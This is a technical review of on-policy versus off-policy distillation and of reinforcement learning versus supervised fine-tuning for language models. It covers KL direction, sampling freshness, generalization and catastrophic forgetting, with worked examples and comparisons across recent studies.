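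The method is meant to remove exposure bias, the language-model version of the mismatch that lets driving errors compound. A student trained on a teacher's responses learns only to continue the teacher's text, but when it is used it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

### Two directions and one token

Write π for the student, π_T for the teacher and s_t for the prompt plus all tokens before position t. On-policy distillation usually minimizes

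E_{y∼π} Σ_t KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_T(· | s_t) ).

This is the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher as the reference policy and no reward. Researchers call this direction, KL(π ‖ π_T), reverse KL. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's responses in effect minimizes the opposite direction, KL(π_T ‖ π), which is called forward KL.

If the teacher's full probabilities are available, developers can combine either direction with either model's text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how each direction changes the student's logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Training moves the logit of each token v in proportion to

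π_T(v) − π(v) for forward KL, and

π(v) · ( D − log( π(v) / π_T(v) ) ) for reverse KL,

where D is the reverse KL at that position.

Suppose the student is halfway through a math problem and the next token begins step A, B or C. Both models often take A, only the teacher often takes B, and C is a mistake.

| Next step | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Logit change, forward KL | Logit change, reverse KL |
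|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.79 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.49 | +0.48 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.01 | −0.38 | −0.84 |

Forward KL mainly trains the student to use B. Reverse KL moves probability from C to A and barely affects B, because it weights each term by the student's own probability, which is low for B. Reverse KL may therefore suit a small student that couldn't carry out method B anyway.

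To save memory, many programs score only the token that the student wrote. If it wrote C, the score is log(0.01/0.39), or about −3.7. With a step size of 0.1, one update lowers the probability of C from 39% to 29% and raises the probability of A from 60% to 70%. The average update over the student's choices is proportional to the reverse KL column. But B receives its score of +3.9 only when the student writes it, which happens once in 100 attempts.

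### The case in favor

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) builds on generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), introduced in a 2023 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, on a similar method called MiniLLM, and on the training of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The lab replicated a Qwen3 result in which on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. The GPU-hour figures probably come from the Qwen team's own experiment.

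A saving of this size is plausible because reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for a whole response, while a teacher scores every token. This comparison shows the value of detailed feedback, but not that the student has to write the text, since a teacher can score every token of its own responses too. To test whether the student's writing matters, researchers have to keep the teacher's scoring the same and vary whether the student or the teacher writes the text.

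### Sampling once or sampling continually

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student has to keep writing new text. In its alternative, Semi-OPD, the initial student writes one response to each of about 14,000 math problems, and the teacher evaluates these responses once. The student then trains on them with the same loss as before. The program recalculates the student's probabilities at every step, so a token's score still changes as the student learns.

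Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on 17 student-teacher pairs, using models with 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. Semi-OPD had higher accuracy on competition problems, averaged over training, in 14 of the pairs. Its lead tended to be larger when the student and teacher started out more different. To measure this difference, they took each model's 64 most likely next tokens at every position in the initial student's responses and calculated the share that the two models had in common. The correlation between this overlap and Semi-OPD's lead was −0.73.

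In two of the 14 pairs, the lead was less than 0.3 points. Almost all the pairs with low overlap come from the Qwen3 family, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between model families. Among the 11 Qwen3 pairs alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.55. This result depends heavily on two pairs with an overlap of around 70%.

The next table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for two very different pairs.

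| Student and teacher | Overlap | Untrained student | Continual sampling | Sampling once | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 and its math expert | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The difference in the Qwen3 row is inflated. Zhao and colleagues took the 26.2 from another paper, where training used responses of up to 16,000 tokens, while Semi-OPD's stopped at 4,000. When both methods had the shorter limit, Semi-OPD finished 9.5 points ahead, and its saving in computing time fell from 11-fold to about 2-fold. With Nemotron, both methods had the same limit and almost matched the teacher, and sampling once took 66 GPU hours instead of 301.

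When the teacher rather than the student wrote the fixed responses, the results were worse than Semi-OPD's on both pairs the team tested. The evidence for training on student-written text is therefore stronger than the evidence for continually refreshing it. The summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues, which also sampled only once, supports the same conclusion.

The comparison may be unfair to teacher-written text, though. A loss computed only on the sampled token estimates reverse KL if that token came from the current student. For tokens sampled from the teacher, forward KL would be the natural loss. Tokens from the initial student cause a similar but probably smaller mismatch once training has changed the student.

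Continual sampling did better when the student was a base model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, because its initial responses were so poor. On a pair with 86.8% overlap, switching from Semi-OPD to continual sampling improved the student further. On pairs with low overlap, accuracy after the switch moved toward the level that continual sampling alone reached, even if this meant losing gains from Semi-OPD.

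### Why the teacher's advice gets worse

A teacher model only predicts how a text is likely to continue, which may not be how to correct it, whereas a driving instructor who finds the car at the curb will steer it back onto the road. If a solution has already started over dozens of times with the word "wait", the most likely next word may be another "wait". The teacher's probabilities may also be unreliable for such a text, because the teacher would hardly ever write one itself and has probably seen few like it in training.

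Zhao and colleagues give the example of finding the hundreds digit of 1 + 12 + 123 + … + 123456789. The initial student correctly answered 2 in 5,688 tokens. After 201 steps of continual sampling, the student calculated the correct digit partway through its response, then repeatedly changed its answer and hit the 16,384-token limit without finishing.

Responses were 7% to 113% longer under continual sampling in 15 of the 16 pairs where the team tracked length. In the other pair, they became shorter, and continual sampling had the better average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the teacher is poorly matched, longer responses move further from what it would write, which makes the teacher's scores less useful and the student's next responses worse. This can't happen with Semi-OPD, because the text never changes.

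In another test of continual sampling, raising the length limit hurt a teacher-student pair with low overlap but helped a pair with higher overlap. Cutting responses short is only a partial remedy, because the later tokens also contain useful information. Training on only the first quarter of each fixed response gave lower accuracy than training on full responses, even with the same total number of training tokens.

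These results fit the explanation, but longer responses are usually also further from the teacher's own text, so the results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of that distance. A study cited in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study found that teachers were less able to reach the correct answer when they had to continue a longer passage written by the student.

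### Separating the text from the loss

Most comparisons pair teacher-written text with forward KL and student-written text with reverse KL, so they can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of the KL direction. Piskorz and colleagues tested all four combinations at two learning rates. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student to match 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

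The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the KL divergence made more difference, with accuracy ranging across configurations from 71% to 73% for forward KL and from 35% to 72% for reverse KL. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had the largest effect on skills outside the training task. Scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points on average at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, whether the text came from the student or the teacher.

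To see how sensitive each loss is to the source of the text, the team then generated text from mixtures of the two models, ranging from heavily weighted toward the teacher to heavily weighted toward the student. With forward KL, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80% throughout. With reverse KL and the lower learning rate, accuracy was much higher on text closer to the student's. The formulas suggest this is because a logit can change by at most 1 under forward KL, while reverse KL contains a log-ratio that can grow without limit when the student gives high probability to a token to which the teacher gives almost none.

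With forward KL, the student learned well from its own text even though that text was mostly incoherent for part of training, which complicates the account of bad advice. Zhao and colleagues used only reverse KL, so forward KL might have prevented some of the failures they saw. But the puzzles needed only short responses, and incoherence may do more harm over thousands of tokens.

Student-written text did help on harder problems. After training on Countdown puzzles with three numbers, students tried puzzles with four, and those trained on text closer to their own were 10% to 15% more accurate under both losses. This advantage did not reliably last through further training with rewards. On a mathematics dataset with longer answers, student-written text with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy at the lower learning rate, but the team ran each configuration only once.

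Student-written text can also keep the student from copying the teacher's irrelevant habits. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students in three of the four combinations switched almost completely to Spanish. In the fourth, which used student-written text and reverse KL, the student mostly kept to English. They suspect that the teacher still gave a high probability to English continuations of the student's English text, so training didn't push the student to switch.

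### Averaging several teachers

Di and colleagues show that forward and reverse KL also lead to different policies when a student learns from several teachers in turn. Forward KL leads to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, while reverse KL leads to a weighted geometric average, which raises each probability to the power of its teacher's weight and multiplies the results.

Suppose there are ten possible answers. An expert teacher with 90% of the weight gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and an uninformed second teacher gives each answer 10%. The forward KL average gives the correct answer 90% and the reverse KL average gives it 98%, so reverse KL preserves more of the expert's knowledge. But if the second teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the forward average gives it 89% and the reverse average gives it 38%. Probabilities this small are common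 for whole responses, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its many tokens.

The same analysis applies to a single teacher if developers also penalize the student for moving away from its initial policy, which then acts as a second teacher.

Reverse KL can also favor a wrong start in long responses. In another example from the paper, the expert takes the correct first step 99% of the time, and its later tokens are then highly predictable. After a wrong first step, the expert chooses each later token at random. A second teacher, with 10% of the weight, always chooses at random. The geometric average of the two teachers favors a start that leaves many similarly likely continuations. By the paper's formula, this average's probability of the correct first step falls from 98% in a one-token response to 11% in a 100-token response, while the forward average's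 stays at 94%.

This result may explain less about practical failures than the misleading teacher does. It describes the policy with the lowest reverse KL over whole responses, but ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't account for how each token affects the text that follows. A student flexible enough to learn each token's probability separately would keep the probability of the correct first step at about 98%, however long the response.

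### When the teacher's probabilities provably help

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned language models that matched experts trained from the same base model. They also tried on-policy distillation with those experts, but it improved neither accuracy nor training speed. They then proved that on-policy distillation can help when the student can't represent the teacher, even if a whole response counts as a single action, so errors can't compound.

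Suppose a teacher solves 999 of 1,000 problems with a shortcut that is too difficult for the student, and the remaining one with a longer method that the student could learn. The teacher's responses then hardly ever show the useful method. Zhang and colleagues prove that any offline learner can lose on the order of

C · log|Π| / N

points from N recorded responses, up to the maximum of 1, where C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best student policy to its probability under the teacher. Here C is 1,000. If log|Π| = 20, the student needs on the order of 200,000 responses to bring its loss down to 0.1 points. In on-policy distillation, the student can try its own methods and ask the teacher about each one. Even a probability of 0.001 distinguishes the useful method from one that the teacher would never use.

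This works only if the teacher's probabilities indicate which responses are good. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's log-probability into three parts:

log π_T(y | x) = α · r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x).

Here r is the true reward, α is how strongly the teacher's probabilities reflect it, h covers other influences on those probabilities, such as a bias toward short answers, and b depends only on the prompt. Suppose the trained student scores within ε of the best possible on the distillation objective, and any policy that scores this well has an average h at most δ above that of the best student policy. Then the student's average true reward is at most (ε + δ)/α points below that of the best student policy. With α = 10 and ε = δ = 0.5, that is 0.1 points.

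In their illustration, each response is a point on a plane and scores 1 if it lies above the horizontal axis and 0 otherwise. The teacher's responses are centered two units up and two to the left. A student that can move only up and down is unaffected by the teacher's preference for the left, so it matches the teacher's height and scores 0.98 on average. Another student can move only along a diagonal that rises to the right. The teacher's preference for the left pulls this student down the diagonal as much as the teacher's height pulls it up, so its closest match to the teacher is centered at the origin and scores 0.5 on average. It could score almost 1 by moving up and to the right.

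A 1.5-billion-parameter student improved from 25.0% to 32.8% on AIME problems with one 7-billion-parameter teacher, but only to 27.1% with another. Zhang and colleagues' estimated bound was lower for the better teacher. The estimate requires rewards for many versions of the trained student, so it helps explain the result but isn't a practical way to choose a teacher in advance.

The guarantee for a limited number of samples replaces C with a similar ratio that compares the best student policy with the base model. This bound suggests that samples from the base model would be enough without being refreshed, as in Semi-OPD.

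### What teacher-written text can still do

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that a student can achieve a low reverse KL without writing any text, provided the teacher's full probabilities are available. A suitable algorithm can then learn from teacher-written text at the same optimal rate as from student-written text. The guarantee is relative to the best policy in the student's class, up to a factor that can grow with response length, and it assumes that the teacher assigns reasonable probability to whatever the student might write.

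This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because a low reverse KL doesn't guarantee a high reward. In the shortcut example, even the best student policy has a reverse KL of about 6.9 nats on the problems where the teacher almost always uses the shortcut, so a guarantee that the student comes within some factor of that value doesn't ensure that it gets the answers right.

Liu and colleagues also show that common on-policy methods can get stuck with a bad student. This can happen when the bad student often reaches a situation that a better student would handle poorly but almost never get into. The better student then looks worse on the bad student's text, so training keeps the bad one. Their algorithm corrects this by giving less weight to text that the student being evaluated would rarely write.

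Learning from student-written text can also take far more data if the student gets only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. With 1,000 possible tokens and a large enough policy class, the student may need more than 100 times as many responses, ignoring constants. Teacher-written text avoids this problem because the teacher's choice of token is informative. In the earlier math problem, the teacher's solutions use method B about half the time, while the student tries it once in 100 attempts.

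## Training on rewards compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations

Developers with a set of problems can fine-tune a language model on written solutions, or let it write its own and reward the good ones with reinforcement learning (RL). Many hope that, compared with fine-tuning, RL will make the model more likely to surpass whoever wrote the solutions, do better on unfamiliar tasks and keep more of its old skills. These are separate claims, and most experiments on them change several things at once.

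### Going beyond the demonstrator

The log loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the expert's. If the expert solves 60% of the problems, so does a perfect copy. An imperfect copy may do better, for example by not reproducing some of the expert's random mistakes, but minimizing the loss doesn't optimize for that.

A reward removes this ceiling. If developers keep only the expert's correct answers, the target becomes 100% accuracy on every problem the expert sometimes solves. RL does the same with the model's own answers. Assigning a reward only requires recognizing a good answer, which may be easier than writing one.

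OpenAI's InstructGPT models (2022) learned from both demonstrations and human comparisons of model responses. Labelers preferred their responses to those of models trained only on demonstrations. This comparison was between models, so it doesn't show that either kind wrote better than the demonstrators.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur et al., 2025) proves that methods using a reward can outperform copying successful solutions given the same amount of data, and that the gap widens as solutions get longer. The theorem requires the base model's correct solutions to vary, for instance in length and style, so that an imitator has to learn much that doesn't affect the score. It also requires the model's rewards to be spread out enough that some of its solutions score clearly above its average.

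A model that never succeeds gets nothing from a 0/1 reward. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and response i gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about an 8% chance of getting at least one of eight right.

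This happens often. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on roughly 17,000 math problems, with eight responses to each, found a correct answer to only about 10,000 of them. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), the base models earned so little reward on two puzzle games that the team fine-tuned them on worked solutions for ten steps before RL. Demonstrations can help in such cases because they can teach a model something it would never have written itself.

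### Does RL generalize better?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compares fine-tuning with RL on tasks that include a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Fine-tuned models did well under the familiar rules but often failed under the new ones. Models trained with RL after some fine-tuning did better under the new rules.

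Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", and their success rate fell to zero when the prompt asked for numbers or letters instead. When the team gave the new instructions but scored the answers under the old ones, a Qwen model succeeded in 93% of games. It could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed in training.

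Changing the four command words from example to example fixed this. The same model then succeeded in 84% to 92% of games with unfamiliar commands. It still did poorly on larger boards with more boxes, where it also needed demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning. With both changes, it solved 40% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 10% for the model trained with RL. In the card game with the new values, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the RL model. RL still did better in one case, when a Llama model had to combine five cards instead of four (37% compared with 23%).

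Both methods used the same starting models and tasks, but fine-tuning also used worked solutions from another model that had itself gone through RL on each game. Lin and colleagues kept only the correct solutions, so fine-tuning passed on what RL had already found. The RL baseline was also weak in places. After RL, the Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on, compared with 99% after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test variants, which a developer facing new instructions couldn't do.

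Hou and colleagues kept the starting model and the math problems fixed and varied the solutions used in training. They tested the trained models on twelve sets of questions outside mathematics, where RL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but not on the other questions. But RL had used eight responses per problem. When they fine-tuned on as many correct responses as RL had used, about 39,000, most of the gap disappeared. Adding about 98,000 incorrect responses to match RL's total closed the rest, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain correct steps.

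Fine-tuning on one solution per problem worked better when the solutions came from the RL-trained version of the same model than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. In the largest test, fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B produced a model that did better than the RL-trained model on questions that neither had trained on. With a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture did about as well as RL (42.6 compared with 42.5), and solutions from Qwen3-14B alone reached 39.7.

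Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more of the rarely used solution methods. When a language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on other subjects.

Some of the gap may be due to answer formatting. After fine-tuning on the smaller Qwen3-14B dataset, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 10%, while the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. The 1.1% score is so far below chance that many answers were probably in a form the grading program couldn't read, which makes it a poor measure of reasoning.

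### Rewriting the expert's solutions

If solutions close to the model's own style are easier to learn from, developers could rewrite the expert's solutions in that style. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, do this before ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Cut the current version of a solution at a random point.
2. Show the base model the expert's solution and have it continue from the cut in its own words.
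3. Accept or reject the new version by a rule that favors text the base model would be likely to write without seeing the expert's solution.
4. Repeat, building up the solution in blocks of 32 tokens.

The ideal rewritten data would follow the base model's distribution, restricted to correct solutions. No other distribution over correct solutions is closer to the base model in KL divergence. Suppose a problem has three correct solutions, which the base model writes with probabilities 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, and the expert always writes the last one. The expert's data are then log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, from the base model. The ideal data would contain the three solutions in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%, and would be log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, away.

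On hard math problems, a model with 3 billion parameters started at 31.5% and fell to 24.3% after fine-tuning on the original solutions. It reached 45.7% with GRPO and 49.5% after fine-tuning on solutions rewritten for it. RL after that fine-tuning raised it to 54.5%. GRPO did slightly better on GSM8K, a set of easier problems. Solutions rewritten for a different model worked badly, so the benefit doesn't come simply from clearer writing.

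All methods started from the same model and problems, but GRPO did not use the expert's solutions. The rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Rewriting one solution of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating about 270,000 tokens by the formula in Karan and colleagues' paper, although the developer only has to do this once per solution.

### Keeping old skills

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They tried dozens of training settings for both RL and fine-tuning so that they could compare models that scored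 equally on the new task. At equal scores, the models trained with RL had lost little of their earlier ability, while the fine-tuned models had lost much more. In a separate test on the science questions, fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

To find out what determines forgetting, they built a small task that they could repeat hundreds of times. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. It had earlier learned to recognize clothes as well, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. One fine-tuning dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, whereas RL rewarded any correct answer. The best predictor of forgetting was

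E_x KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ),

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model afterwards and x is an input from the new task. A curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. For the language models it explained 71%. Developers can calculate the number without any data from the old tasks.

When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original answers and fine-tuned on those, the network forgot even less than it did with RL.

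They then asked which part of RL protects old skills. RL differs from fine-tuning in training on the model's own responses and in pushing the model away from wrong ones. On the science questions, they tested every combination:

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
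| Responses from other models | Fine-tuning: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

The results vary by row but hardly by column, so on-policy data matter here and negative examples don't. But the responses in the bottom row were both fixed in advance and written by other models, with GPT-4o writing the correct ones, so the table can't separate the effects of these two properties.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) tests these properties separately. Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on correct responses they had written before training began still forgot a great deal. When the models wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, even with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, so the penalty isn't what protects old skills.

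The difference between RL and fine-tuning could be very large. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on a bigger model's solutions to number puzzles gained 25.5 points on the puzzles but lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost nothing elsewhere. On instruction following, fine-tuning gained more than GRPO (25.2 points compared with 18.4), but it also lost more on other tasks (27.8 compared with 3.4). A lower learning rate reduced the damage from fine-tuning, as in the distillation test by Piskorz and colleagues, but it usually reduced the gain too.

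### Why old responses of the model's own are not enough

Fine-tuning on the model's own earlier responses failed, which is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct responses gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. They measure closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀), the opposite direction from their predictor of forgetting. Under further conditions, which neural networks don't generally meet, RL converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. But correct responses sampled once from the original model already come from the closest always-correct distribution, so fine-tuning on them should have been nearly harmless.

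A likely reason is that training doesn't stop at the ideal distribution. It uses only a few responses per prompt, and when these are fixed, it can keep making those particular texts more likely. Fresh responses from the model limit this. Training a model on its own unfiltered responses changes nothing on average, as in the linear version of SPIN, so once all its responses are correct and the filter removes none, the average update is zero.

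Chen and colleagues instead picture the model's behavior as having one peak for old skills and another for the new task. Forward KL, which fine-tuning minimizes, spreads the model's probability over the new target and takes some from the old peak. Reverse KL, which corresponds to RL, can move the second peak onto the new target without changing the first. In their simulation, this prevented forgetting only if the model started with two separate peaks. With a single peak, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. Even with two peaks, it began to cause forgetting when the new target was far away.

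They also doubt that KL divergence determines forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on its own old responses had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points, while fine-tuning on another model's responses gave a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9. The figures of 27% and 71% aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to pooled results from different tasks and estimated each divergence from 100 examples. RL had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in nearly all their comparisons. Divergence therefore seems useful as a warning sign of forgetting, but less reliable as an explanation for it.

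### Separating the reward from the data

A 0/1 reward can act simply as a filter. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove the KL penalty and the group averages from GRPO, which leaves the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the current model's responses that earn the reward. They call the method reward-free, although the filter contains the same information as the reward.

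They used it to shorten a model's reasoning, keeping only correct responses of at most 3,500 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and accuracy rose slightly, from 59.0% to 59.9%. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, they collected responses in batches large enough for 50 training steps instead of sampling new ones at each step. Responses became only modestly shorter, and accuracy dropped substantially. This agrees with the finding that fresh data matter, although the test measured reasoning length, not forgetting. How fresh the data must be may depend on the task, since sampling new responses once per pass was enough for Chen and colleagues.

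The experiments on forgetting separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data fairly well. Shenfeld and colleagues filtered the fine-tuning answers for mathematics and science by correctness, and Chen and colleagues filtered all of theirs, so fine-tuning, like training on rewards, used information about which answers were right. Self-distillation uses on-policy data without a reward, with a copy of the model that can see the expert's solution acting as the teacher. Karan and colleagues trained a model on medical questions and measured its average score on five older benchmarks. The score was 59.7% before training, 35.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 50.1% after self-distillation and 51.6% after fine-tuning on their resampled solutions. Having the model rewrite each solution once, with no repeated sampling, gave 51.2%. Most of the protection against forgetting in this test therefore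 came from using text close to the model's own, even though that text was fixed before training.

We still can't separate the effects of the reward and on-policy practice on generalization. The most successful fine-tuning data in the replies to Chu and colleagues came largely from models that had already gone through RL. Both the reward and on-policy practice shaped those data, so we can't tell from them which one produced the useful solutions.

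### What a fair comparison has to equalize

Each study held some things fixed and let others vary.

| Study | Held fixed | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Starting models and tasks | Source of the reasoning, amount of training |
| Hou and colleagues | Starting model and problems; in the largest test, also the number of responses | Source of the responses, cost of the earlier RL run |
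| Karan and colleagues | Starting model and problems | Computation, access to expert solutions |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Starting model, prompts and score on the new task | Authors and number of responses |
| Chen and colleagues | Starting models and prompts | Score on the new task; in some tests, authors of the responses |

In the language-model tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, RL generated 64 responses per prompt, while fine-tuning on mathematics and science used one answer. A comparison that matches only prompts therefore gives RL more text to learn from. Matching only training steps leaves out the compute needed to generate that text. Hou and colleagues found that the number of responses strongly affects generalization, and it could affect forgetting too.

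The cost of labels depends on the task. A program can check a million math answers against an answer key for almost nothing, but someone has to produce the key, and a medical answer needs a doctor or a capable model to grade it. If an RL-trained model writes the demonstrations, their cost includes training that model, which matters to a developer deciding whether to run RL at all but not to one who already has such a model.

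Data quality is the hardest to equalize, because a correct solution may suit one model and not another. One way to do so would be to fine-tune the same model, with the same problems and computing budget, on correct solutions from three sources: an outside expert, the model before training, and the model as it changes during training. Each version would get the same number of solutions and its own best learning rate, and the versions would be compared at equal scores on the new task. Running all three again without the correctness filter would show what the reward adds. Chen and colleagues come closest to this design, but they tested the version with fresh responses only on Qwen models and only for instruction following and general knowledge.
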